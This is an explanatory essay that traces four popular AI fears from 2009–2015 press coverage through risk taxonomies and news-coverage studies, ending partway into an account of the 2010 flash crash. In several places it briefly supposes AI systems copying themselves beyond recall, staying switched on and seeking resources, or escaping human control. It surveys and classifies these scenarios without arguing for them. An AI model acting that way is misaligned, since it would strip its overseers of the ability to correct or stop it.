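# Four popular AI fears and their evidence: automated trading, autonomous weapons, seductive assistants and self-replicating AI

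## Where the four fears come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the craft of building computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Worries about it are about as old as the field. Newspapers, films and popular books have mostly told them as a handful of stories, and four of these keep coming back:

- Programs that buy and sell shares react to one another faster than any person can step in. Prices collapse, and people who never went near the programs lose money.
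- A weapon, once somebody has switched it on, picks its own target and attacks. It hits the wrong people, or it makes killing so cheap that governments and gangs do more of it.
- A lonely person grows fond of a chatbot that always answers and never tires. The fondness pushes out other people, or it gives whoever runs the chatbot a way to steer what that person believes and buys.
- An AI system copies itself onto other computers, and the copies do the same. By the time anyone decides to switch it off, nobody can find all of it.

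### From fixed rules to agents

The stories differ greatly in how clever the machine has to be. A market crash requires hardly any cleverness. A program with fixed rules follows instructions that a programmer wrote beforehand, such as to sell if the price falls five per cent below yesterday's close. It follows the rule even when doing so is foolish, and two such programs can trigger each other's sales.

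A system that learns gets its rule from examples. The makers of a modern spam filter give it thousands of messages that people have already sorted, rather than a list of words that mark junk mail. A training procedure then adjusts numbers inside the filter until it sorts the messages as people did. The makers can measure how often the filter is right, but they usually can't tell from those numbers why it marked a particular message as junk.

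A language model, the basis of today's chatbots, is a learning system trained to continue text. The model receives a passage with the next word hidden and gives every candidate word a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the real next word slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and further training teaches it to give helpful replies. The weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model on a sufficiently powerful computer.

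An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person approving each one. Typically, a language model writes a command, such as a web search, a payment or a change to a file. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. An agent with a brokerage account can buy shares, while a chatbot without tools can only suggest buying them.

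The four stories took their present shape before today's chatbots and agents existed. People who wrote about AI between 2009 and 2015 mostly pictured either simple programs or a machine in the distant future with its own goals.

### Four kinds of evidence

How seriously to take each story depends on what kind of support it has, and there are four kinds. Suppose a town wants to know whether roundabouts make junctions safer.

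A field record documents harm or use that somebody has seen in the world, such as a police log of collisions at a roundabout. An experiment is a controlled test on real people or systems. A council could run one by choosing ten of twenty similar junctions by lot, rebuilding them as roundabouts and comparing them with the other ten. A simulation is a model of the world, such as a computer program that sends imaginary cars through an imaginary roundabout. An argument is reasoning alone, such as a resident's reasoning that drivers who have to slow down will hit each other less hard.

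Any of these can mislead. The log proves that collisions happened and leaves the cause open. The experiment settles the cause for those twenty junctions and perhaps for no others. A simulation is as good as the engineer's assumptions about drivers. Argument can reach things that have never happened yet, which is why people who write about future AI lean on it so heavily, but one false premise can ruin it without anybody noticing. (A test of a real AI system inside a sealed laboratory network counts as an experiment: the system is real, even if its surroundings are not.)

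By this measure, the popular writing that spread the four fears relies almost entirely on argument. The one dramatic real event it cites is the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Computer worms and armed drones were also real, though the drones had human pilots.

### The Asilomar panel and its headlines

The closest thing to a common starting point for the four fears is a meeting of researchers who were mostly not afraid. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, commissioned a panel on the long-term effects of AI on society, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel had twenty-five participants, according to the IJCAI conference programme entry *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, and met in February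 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the dangers of gene splicing in 1975. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI asked for a response to popular worries about loss of human control, and mentioned films on that theme and the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's idea that machines might design better machines in a runaway series.

The panel presented its thinking to fellow researchers on 15 July 2009. Ten days later, John Markoff reported on it in the *New York Times* under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". *New Scientist* followed with "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists both articles in its record of the coverage. Markoff's examples included drones that came close to acting on their own, programs that simulate empathy, and computer worms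 that resist removal, so his article already covered autonomous weapons, seductive assistants and a precursor of self-replicating AI.

The chairs' own account appeared in August, after the headlines, with a very different emphasis. Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, does not mention trading and mentions weapons only once, in a passage about legal liability that lists "the targeting of weapons" beside medical therapy as an example of a high-stakes decision. The chairs also discussed worms, but they feared that criminals or hostile governments would write malware that gathers information about its victims over time and then secretly does damage, rather than a worm that multiplies beyond recall. They added that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this yet. They came closest to the later fear when they discussed simulated feelings and asked what follows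 when systems "appear to care and nurture" but feel nothing.

The chairs reported overall scepticism about loss of control, the subject of Markoff's headline. The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming and suggested that scientists explain to the public the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The chairs also played down the comparison with 1975. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI had progressed so slowly that its own researchers were a little disappointed. They wanted more research on checking what complex systems might do, but they proposed no limits on research, though Markoff had opened his article by saying that computer scientists were debating such limits.

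Markoff's newspaper article changed the weight of the topics that the panel discussed, but it did not invent them. The panellists also disagreed among themselves. In Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow complained that the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". He also reported that David McAllester, who had chaired the panel's group on control, thought machines would definitely outthink people eventually, and possibly within a couple of decades. From outside the panel, the essay *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* objected to the reassurance itself. The reassurance soon became less convincing within the field, too. About five years later, Selman reported in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides, that sentiment had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers, chiefly because computers had at last begun to see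 and hear.

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched thirty years of the *New York Times*, more than three million articles, for paragraphs that mention AI, and paid three people to label each of the roughly 8,000 they found. Coverage rose steeply from late 2009. They call the cause unclear but note that the revival of neural networks and the front-page story on Asilomar both came before the rise. That story was about Horvitz's own panel. Fear of losing control, as a share of AI articles, more than tripled between the 1980s and the study's last years. That finding rests on only 231 mentions in three decades, and a mention counted if just one of the three labellers marked it. Throughout the period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

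### Popular writing, 2013 to 2015

The fear of automated trading came from the flash crash and took two forms that have little in common.

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention* in October 2013. The book is mainly about the intelligence explosion, as is the extract that Gizmodo printed under the title *The Intelligence Explosion*. It also includes a scenario from Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist with posts at Harvard and MIT, in which finance gives rise to general AI, meaning a system with a human-level grasp of the world. ThinkAdvisor's *Are Killer Robots the Next Black Swan* (2014) quotes his reasoning. A crude trading program sells because another fund is selling, as happened in the flash crash. A better program would first work out how the sell-off affects other funds and the whole market. An even better one would simulate many markets in parallel and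 keep a strategy ready for each. This program would need a model of the world that includes itself, so making it "self-aware" would be very profitable. Wissner-Gross called finance a candidate for "the primordial ooze" and thought that general AI might emerge by accident from the interaction of many such programs.

Barrat's scenario rests on argument alone. A program that predicts how its own orders will move prices has a model of itself in a narrow, ordinary sense, but the scenario doesn't explain how it would go on to develop a general understanding of the world. ThinkAdvisor's article raises a related objection, that nobody knows how to program self-awareness. In the scenario, the crash is a mistake that a smarter program would avoid, so Barrat fears a trading system that works too well.

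By April 2015, trading was only an example in Barrat's writing. He wrote in a *Huffington Post* article that superintelligent machines will become self-protective and seek resources, whether their job is to mine asteroids, "pick stocks" or run the water supply. He credits the AI scientist Steve Omohundro with the underlying idea that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources. Omohundro quoted the article with thanks in Omohundro (2015), *Huffington Post article supporting our work!*. The psychologist Gary Marcus had already replied to the idea in *The New Yorker* in 2013. He argued that AI at the time showed no such drives, though he granted that machines' goals might change as they got smarter.

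Marcus himself supplied the other version in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (Marcus, 2014), an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*. He put superintelligent machines decades away and focused on the power people were already giving ordinary software, with stock markets and self-driving cars as his two examples. The website OODA Loop quoted his sharpest statement of the claim, that "mediocre computer programs can cause significant damage if left unchecked". He could point to flash crashes, in which small bugs, which are hard to remove completely, had cost hundreds of millions of dollars in minutes. His proposed remedies were modest: research on proving that programs do what they should, and laws for automated systems in particular risky uses. A commenter on a summary of the essay, who signed himself DCL and had worked in AI since 1958, wrote that nothing in AI had ever frightened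 him "except trusting it to work!", which is very nearly what Marcus had argued.

The most famous example appeared between Barrat's book and Marcus's essay. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote an article for *The Independent*, which ran it as *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, after a film then in cinemas. One widely quoted sentence brings together markets, manipulation and weapons, but it differs from the popular fears. The writers imagine a future technology "outsmarting financial markets" rather than crashing them, and "out-manipulating human leaders" rather than lonely people at home. It would also out-invent human researchers and develop weapons "we cannot even understand", though the sentence doesn't specify who would select the targets. Weapons that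 choose and eliminate targets appear earlier in the article, as something that armed forces were considering in the near term. The article doesn't mention self-copying software, but it does describe machines that repeatedly improve their own design.

Nick Bilton's *New York Times* column of November 2014, "Artificial Intelligence as a Threat", came closer to the full list. He began with small mishaps, such as a rogue computer that briefly derails the stock market, and went on to autonomous weapons. He also took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom the image of microscopic robots that copy themselves. These are physical machines, descended from the older "grey goo" fear, rather than software copying itself across a network. A month earlier, IT Jungle's *As I See It* (2014), a column in the computing trade press, had raised the fear that AI itself will take "a quantum leap in brainpower" and gain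 the ability to replicate, and mentioned this alongside weaponised germs. The idea of self-replication has a much longer history, from John von Neumann's theory of self-copying machines to the first network worms.

Other writers then reused these items. Johnson's *A "Futurehunter" Examines the Dangers of Stock Trading*, an extract from a popular book, presented the flash crash as the standard example of trading systems that people cannot always control. In November 2015, All That's Interesting's *Why The World's Greatest Minds Think Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's Greatest Threat* put armed drones and the flash crash under the heading "Weaponized Artificial Intelligence" and blamed the crash on "relatively simple versions of AI". The article provides little evidence about markets or weapons, but it shows how a list can change the way an event is understood. Nobody had aimed the crash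 at anyone, and it was classed as a weapon only because the article listed it under that heading.

### What *Her* added

The assistant scenario comes more from a film, Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), than from essays. People had confided in chatbots since ELIZA in the 1960s, and Markoff had mentioned simulated empathy, but *Her* turned the idea into a story. Theodore, a lonely man going through a divorce, buys a new operating system that talks. It calls itself Samantha, reads his mail, makes him laugh and becomes his lover. Late in the film, he asks whether it is talking to anyone else and learns that it is holding thousands of other conversations at that moment and is in love with hundreds of other people. Samantha later leaves, along with all the other operating systems.

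*Her* already contains several parts of the later fear: the voice, the constant availability, access to a person's private papers, and a single product that is intimate with many people at once. But nobody uses Samantha to sell Theodore anything or change his vote, and she means him no harm. The fear that assistants will steer people has other origins, and Hawking's mention of "out-manipulating" is closer to it than anything in Jonze's script.

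Some researchers saw these fears as just another robot-uprising story. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI and a member of the 2009 panel, called *Her* and *Transcendence* box-office "fear mongering" in an essay that the blog The Dragon's Tales reposted as *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014). He objected that the dystopian vision equates intelligence with autonomy, as though a smart computer must form its own goals and will. That is a serious reply to the fears about Barrat's self-protecting stock-picker and software that decides to spread. It doesn't address Marcus's buggy trading program, or attachment to chatbots, because a person can come to depend on a chatbot that has no desires.

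### A list without an author

Nobody seems to have compiled these four fears into a list. They recur alongside varying other topics, and often one is missing or appears in a different form. The table compares the article by Hawking and his co-authors with three lists from AI researchers. One of the three, not yet discussed, is the eighteen topics of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University's successor to the Asilomar panel. The study's chair set out these topics in Grosz (2015), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

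| | Trading | Weapons | Assistants | Self-copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | absent | targeting, as a question of liability | systems that appear to care | worms that learn about their victims |
| Hawking and co-authors, 2014 | outsmarting markets | weapons that choose targets; weapons beyond understanding | manipulation of leaders | absent; self-improvement instead |
| Grosz, 2015 | absent; "AI & Economics" | "AI & warfare" | "Psychology of people & smart machines" | absent; "Criminal uses of AI", "Loss of control" |
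| Fast and Horvitz, 2016 | absent | military applications | absent | absent; loss of control |

Weapons are the only item in every row. The researchers' three lists also include much that the four stories leave out, especially job loss, which Fast and Horvitz tracked as a separate concern, and privacy, which is one of Grosz's topics. Trading is missing from all three lists, while Barrat, Bilton and Marcus, who wrote for general readers, all included it. That difference is limited evidence, since Horvitz contributed to all three lists. Selman did mention trading systems in his slides, but as an obstacle to regulation. He suggested that researchers might well agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, because self-driving cars and automated trading need it too.

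## How AI risks are sorted, and which ones the news reports

Counting AI risks, or checking that a safety plan leaves none out, requires categories that meet three conditions. They should all answer the same question, which logicians call having one principle of division. They shouldn't overlap, and together they should cover every case. A list of memorable stories doesn't have to meet these conditions.

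A lost-property office might label its four shelves "umbrellas", "from the bus", "wet" and "expensive". An expensive umbrella left dripping on a bus would belong on all four, while a cheap, dry glove from the station platform would belong on none. The clerk would have trouble finding either, and she couldn't work out how many items she has by adding up the shelves.

The four popular fears are categories of different kinds. Automated trading belongs to a sector, finance. An autonomous weapon is a product. Seduction is an effect on the user, and self-replication is a capability, which a system can have without ever using it. These categories can overlap, so an agent with a brokerage account might also be able to copy itself. Many harms fall under none of them, such as a face-recognition match that leads police to arrest the wrong woman, a forged video of a candidate, or the carbon emissions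 of a data centre.

The four categories also differ in how directly they involve harm. When a market crashes, people have already lost money. When a program copies itself, nobody has been hurt yet, and any harm depends on what the copies do. Asking which of the four is "most likely" therefore compares actual harms with events that could lead to harm.

Sectors and products are useful as headings because they show who should act. Financial supervisors already watch the exchanges, and diplomats already negotiate about weapons. A list that used only sectors, or only products, would work, but mixing them with effects and capabilities causes problems.

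### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers who classify AI risks professionally have had similar trouble. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) criticize existing lists for overlapping, leaving gaps or relying on arbitrary criteria. "Privacy" can refer to different harms in different papers. Only eight of the 65 documents they had gathered by March 2025 defined "risk".

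Their repository, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a public database compiled from other people's lists of AI risks. In April 2024, the team searched a large index of academic publications and several preprint servers. They also followed up references, asked experts what they had missed, and kept adding documents, which gave them 1,612 entries. They then tried to sort the entries using an existing classification, revising its headings when something didn't fit, and repeated this until the headings stopped changing.

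The team created two classifications because the lists it had collected sorted risks in two ways. Some sorted them by how, when or why they arise, with headings such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others sorted them by hazard or harm. Neither classification could replace the other. A developer's mistake can lead to a leak of medical records or to a chatbot that insults its users, and such a leak can also start with a theft. So the team gave each risk a cause and, separately, a domain.

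The causal classification consists of three questions:

- **Entity:** does the risk come from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system?
- **Intent:** is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional)?
- **Timing:** does it arise before the AI system goes into use or afterwards?

Each question also has the answer "other", for mixed or unclear cases. Under the second question, an AI system counts as causing harm "intentionally" if the harm is an expected result of the goal it pursues, even if the system has nothing like a conscious wish.

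The collected documents attribute 41 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 39 per cent to people. They present 34 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and place 62 per cent after deployment and 13 per cent before it. These percentages describe the literature, because the coders recorded each risk as its source presented it and did not judge how likely or serious it was. The category "other" allows the classification to include every risk, but on the question of intent it covers 31 per cent of them, leaving open whether anybody meant the harm.

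The domain classification has seven headings, which the team divides into 24 subdomains:

1. **Discrimination and toxicity:** unfair treatment of groups, and abusive or dangerous content.
2. **Privacy and security:** leaks of personal information, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
3. **Misinformation:** false answers, and the loss of a shared picture of reality.
4. **Malicious actors and misuse:** propaganda, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud.
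5. **Human-computer interaction:** unsafe reliance on AI, and loss of human control over decisions.
6. **Socioeconomic and environmental harms:** concentrated power, worse jobs, races between developers, weak regulation, pollution.
7. **AI system safety, failures and limitations:** systems that pursue their own goals, have dangerous capabilities, fail in use, or interact badly with one another. The team also files the welfare of AI systems here.

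No document covers all 24 subdomains. The average one covers eight, so even specialists' lists leave out most of what other specialists worry about.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under the third heading or the fourth, and the coders placed such cases under the single most relevant one. Although they don't spell this out, the overlap arises because most of the headings name a kind of harm, while "malicious actors" names a culprit and a motive, which are supposed to belong to the causal classification. A made-up scandal about a candidate is misinformation if a chatbot invents it but misuse if a campaign orders it. The domain classification therefore falls slightly short of the first of the three conditions.

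The repository still makes the necessary distinctions far better than the four stories do. It doesn't sort the four fears themselves, but its definitions are detailed enough to show where they would go.

| Fear | What happens | Domain and subdomain | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | programs set off one another's sales | AI system safety: multi-agent risks | AI, unintentional |
| Trading | a trader uses a program to mislead the market | misuse: fraud and manipulation | human, intentional |
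| Weapons | a weapon attacks the wrong target | AI system safety: lack of capability or robustness | AI, unintentional |
| Weapons | an army or gang uses a weapon as intended | misuse: weapon development or use | human, intentional |
| Assistants | a user comes to depend on a chatbot | human-computer interaction: overreliance | AI or unclear, unintentional |
| Assistants | an operator exploits a user's trust | overreliance, or misuse: manipulation | human, intentional |
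| Self-copying | a system copies itself in pursuit of its own goal | AI system safety: AI pursuing its own goals | AI, intentional |
| Self-copying | a criminal releases a self-copying system | AI system safety: dangerous capabilities, or misuse: cyberattacks | human, intentional |

All eight cases would normally arise after deployment, though a system could also copy itself out of a laboratory during testing.

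Each popular fear contains at least two risks, which usually call for different remedies. For example, better testing might keep a weapon from attacking an ambulance by mistake, but it would not stop an army that wants to attack ambulances and may even help it do so.

Finance has no category of its own, partly because the team left out documents about a single industry. The subdomain that best fits a market crash, multi-agent risks, appears in only 5 per cent of the documents. The subdomain that covers lethal autonomous weapons appears in 57 per cent, though it also covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. Overreliance, which covers seductive assistants, appears in 32 per cent, and dangerous capabilities, which include "self-proliferation", in 25 per cent.

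*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, sorts risks differently because it was written to help with the European Union's AI Act. The Act asks the makers of the most capable models to deal with "systemic" risks, roughly those large enough to affect a whole society or economy. The team reviewed 86 academic documents and drew thirteen categories from them. The taxonomy explicitly includes instability in the financial system, under "Economy". Its "Warfare" category covers AI that makes nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons more effective or more prone to failure, but doesn't mention weapons that choose their own targets. Attachment to chatbots has no clear place, except perhaps under "Irreversible change", which includes lasting changes to human relationships. Self-copying would come under "Control".

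The AI Act addresses self-replication more directly. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, lists the risk of models "making copies of themselves" among its examples. This suggests that legislators took the possibility seriously enough to write it down, but it isn't evidence of how probable it is. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* similarly cautions that its thirteen categories record what academics discuss, without assessing whether any of it is plausible.

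### What the news covers

Researchers have also used these classifications to measure which risks newspapers write about. They do so because coverage influences which subjects readers think about, even if it may not change their opinions on those subjects. This effect is called agenda setting.

Most earlier studies charted AI news in general and seldom looked at the risks separately. An exception was Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman's *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, which analyzed 3,098 articles from American and British outlets and found that reporting became more critical during the 2010s. It searched only for the risks of surveillance, biased data, cyberwar and cybercrime, and misinformation, so it can't show how the press covered the four popular fears in those years.

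Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched much more widely for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used a database of online news to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms. Removing company blogs, outlets without a usable political rating and pages their software couldn't retrieve, often because of a paywall, left 42,853 articles. They then used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to pick out the articles that described effects of AI and summarise each negative effect in a sentence. This produced a list of 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

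Two of the authors sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The shares below add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can report several kinds of harm.

| Risk category | Share of articles | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | jobs, finance, deception, elections, the press |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy, discrimination, copyright, crime |
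| Cognitive | 14.2% | emotional harm, over-reliance, loss of human contact |
| Content safety | 8.3% | abuse, sexual images, incitement, AI in warfare |
| Existential | 7.2% | human extinction, collapse of civilisation |
| Environmental | 1.9% | energy, water, mining |

The press gives extinction less space than one might guess from the headlines. Allaham and colleagues conclude that it is more concerned with tangible harms than with superintelligence. They were surprised that emotional harm and abusive content received so little attention, given the damage both do to individuals.

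The ranking, however, covers only six of the team's original twelve categories, because GPT-4o was bad at recognising the others. One of the dropped categories, system and operational risks, includes malfunctions and unsafe autonomous machinery. By the model's unreliable count, it accounted for 14 per cent of all harms, twice as many as the cognitive category, so the cognitive category may not deserve third place. The sorting was rough even within the six remaining categories. GPT-4o found 82 per cent of the harms that the team had marked by hand as societal, but about three in ten of those it called societal belonged elsewhere. The printed instructions to the model also define existential threats as unequal access to technology, apparently by mistake. GPT-4o still found 95 per cent of the existential threats that the team had marked by hand, presumably because the label was clear enough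 without the definition.

Coverage of the four fears is harder to measure. Trading shares a subcategory with jobs and the rest of the economy, and that subcategory appears in about a quarter of the articles. One of the quoted harms is AI "distorting market signals in high-frequency trading", so the subject comes up, but the study doesn't count it separately. Self-replicating AI has no subcategory.

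For the other two fears, the hand-sorted sample is more informative because it uses 31 fine labels. Only 12 of its 1,060 harms were labelled violence and extremism, which covers AI in warfare as well as incitement and weapon-making. Unsafe military systems could instead count as operational misuse, which had 57 cases and also covers bad legal advice and automated decisions about welfare. Mental and emotional harm had 20 cases and over-reliance had 10. The mental and emotional cases make up about 2 per cent of the sample, and not all of them concern attachment to a chatbot, since the label's examples include distorted body image. Economic harm, by comparison, had 140 cases.

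The search terms also bias the sample slightly. They include "autonomous weapon", "weapons system" and "chatbot", but nothing about algorithmic trading or self-replication. A report that blamed a market crash on "algorithms" without mentioning AI would probably have been missed.

### Differences by country and by politics

In July 2025, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by the same three researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), applied the MIT domains to a smaller set of countries. It covered the same period, used much the same procedure, and identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. GPT-4o's sorting matched the human labels much more closely this time, averaging 0.90 across the seven domains, compared with 0.60 across all the categories in the earlier study, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Its lowest score, 0.76, was on human-computer interaction, the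 domain that includes seductive assistants.

The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that report at least one risk in the domain.

| Domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
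| AI system safety | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Socioeconomic harm comes first overall only because American articles make up almost two thirds of the sample. In Britain, India, Australia and Israel, misuse comes first. The differences between countries are larger than chance would easily produce in every domain except privacy, but the smaller samples need some caution. Israel contributed 266 articles and South Africa 206, each mostly from a single outlet, so their figures may reflect that outlet's habits rather than national coverage. The figure for human-computer interaction in both countries rests on 17 articles.

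For the United States, the team also compared outlets by political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1 per cent of articles from outlets on the right and 36.2 per cent from those on the left. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1 per cent on the right and 24.9 per cent on the left. Socioeconomic harm was more common on the left, at 36.7 per cent against 25.7 per cent on the right, but centre-right outlets such as *Forbes* and *Fortune* covered it most, at 40.2 per cent.

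By these numbers, the American right worries more about discrimination than the left does, but the category combines opposite worries. In the examples that Allaham and colleagues quote, outlets on the right reported chatbots that favour left-wing sources and an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Outlets on the left reported mortgage software that rejects applicants of colour, and far-right websites in training data.

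The same happened with two of the headings relevant to the popular fears. Under AI system safety, outlets on the left tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, and those on the right about extinction and loss of control. Under human-computer interaction, the left's example was doctors who accept a program's output without enough scrutiny, while the right's was loneliness and the loss of "genuine human connections". Judging by a handful of quoted phrases, the conservative press seems to have taken up the fear behind *Her*.

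So neither study shows what share of coverage went to any of the four fears. The second comes closest for assistants. Human-computer interaction appears in 9.3 per cent of all the articles, but emotional attachment accounts for only part of that, because the domain also includes doctors' misplaced trust and the handing over of decisions to machines. Deliberate manipulation of users would mostly count as misuse, which also covers propaganda, fraud and weapons. Both samples end in October 2024, so they miss about two years of later reporting.

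### Do dramatic warnings distract from present harms?

The small share of extinction stories is relevant to a long-running dispute about whether talk of AI catastrophe is itself harmful. Some critics argue that it is, because it takes limited attention away from other problems. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on runaway machines, for example, has less time for biased welfare software. Vivid stories tend to get more attention, and they may also suit AI companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical disaster than a present complaint about their products.

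The reply is that worry about one AI risk usually adds to worry about others rather than displacing it, a position stated in the title of a LessWrong essay, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control may become warier of AI in general, and some precautions, such as independent testing before release, address the concerns of both camps.

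If the distraction argument is right about readers, people who have just seen a catastrophe story should care less about present harms than people who haven't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Some read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

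The results contradicted the distraction argument's prediction that catastrophe headlines would reduce concern about present harms. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs stayed high. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about these present harms than about extinction. High initial concern doesn't explain the result, because it leaves little room for a rise but plenty for the predicted fall.

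When Emma Hoes announced the finding, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls the phrase obnoxious, but sensibly concludes from it that if the researchers were biased, it was against the people their result vindicated.

The experiments are strong evidence only about how a few headlines affect people's answers to a questionnaire soon afterwards. Years of such headlines might have a different effect. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes cautiously said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't come "automatically" at the expense of present ones. The dramatic scenario in these experiments was also extinction, and of the four popular fears, only self-copying AI is commonly used to illustrate it. Market crashes and dependence on chatbots are closer to the immediate harms that the experiments compared with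 extinction.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They count "relational instability", damage to mental health and lost jobs among the nearby harms, and argue that these raise public concern where warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting engagement. They attribute that failure to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth, and finding nothing in their own lives to connect with the idea of extinction. They supported their argument by testing messages on 1,063 respondents.

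Such a test measures which wording moves people, whereas an opinion poll would ask a representative sample what they fear without prompting them first. The team also set out to find messages that would mobilise the public, and its members work for organisations with an interest in doing so, including the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. Still, if the team is right, campaigners who rely on warnings of extinction have nearly the opposite problem from the one their critics describe, because those warnings are too weak to hold the public's attention, let alone divert it from anything else.

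The distraction argument is also about institutions. Even if readers can take on new worries without dropping old ones, a newspaper has a limited number of pages and a regulator a limited number of staff. Allaham and colleagues found seven times as many articles on societal risks as on existential risks, which gives the argument little support where newspapers are concerned. But a count of articles can't show what editors would have printed in place of the existential ones. For governments and charities, the evidence would have to come from budgets, staffing and parliamentary time before and after the warnings became prominent, and a survey experiment doesn't measure any of these.

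## Automated trading programs and sudden market crashes

Exchanges log every trade with its time, its price and the accounts on both sides, so investigators can often reconstruct a market crash second by second. They have done this for the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and for a botched software update at the broker Knight Capital in August 2012. Popular accounts sometimes confuse the two, although they had very different causes.

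Algorithmic trading is buying and selling in which a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. The program can be simple. For example, a pension fund selling a large block of shares may use one only to split the block into small orders and spread them over an afternoon. High-frequency trading is a fast form of algorithmic trading in which firms buy and sell many times a second, hold each position briefly, and try to end the day with almost no holdings.

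All these programs send their orders to an order book, the exchange's list of waiting offers to buy and to sell. Suppose the best offers to buy are for 50 contracts at a price of 1,100, 80 at 1,099.75 and 120 at 1,099.50. A trader who has to sell 200 at once uses up the first two offers and part of the third, and the price drops by half a point. If most of those buyers cancel first, the same sale pushes the price down much further. Traders call a market liquid when it can absorb a large order without much change in price. That depends on other traders being willing to trade, and they can cancel their offers in milliseconds.

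### 6 May 2010, step by step

The American futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staffs published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main passages.

The crash started in the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis. If the market falls, the gain on the futures offsets some of the loss on the shares. The timeline below uses New York time.

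1. At 2:32 p.m., on an already nervous day, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. It left the selling to a program that aimed at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no regard to price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, other short-term traders and some long-term investors bought the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought the cheapened futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
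3. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the waiting buy orders added up to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of what had been there at the start of the day.
4. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.
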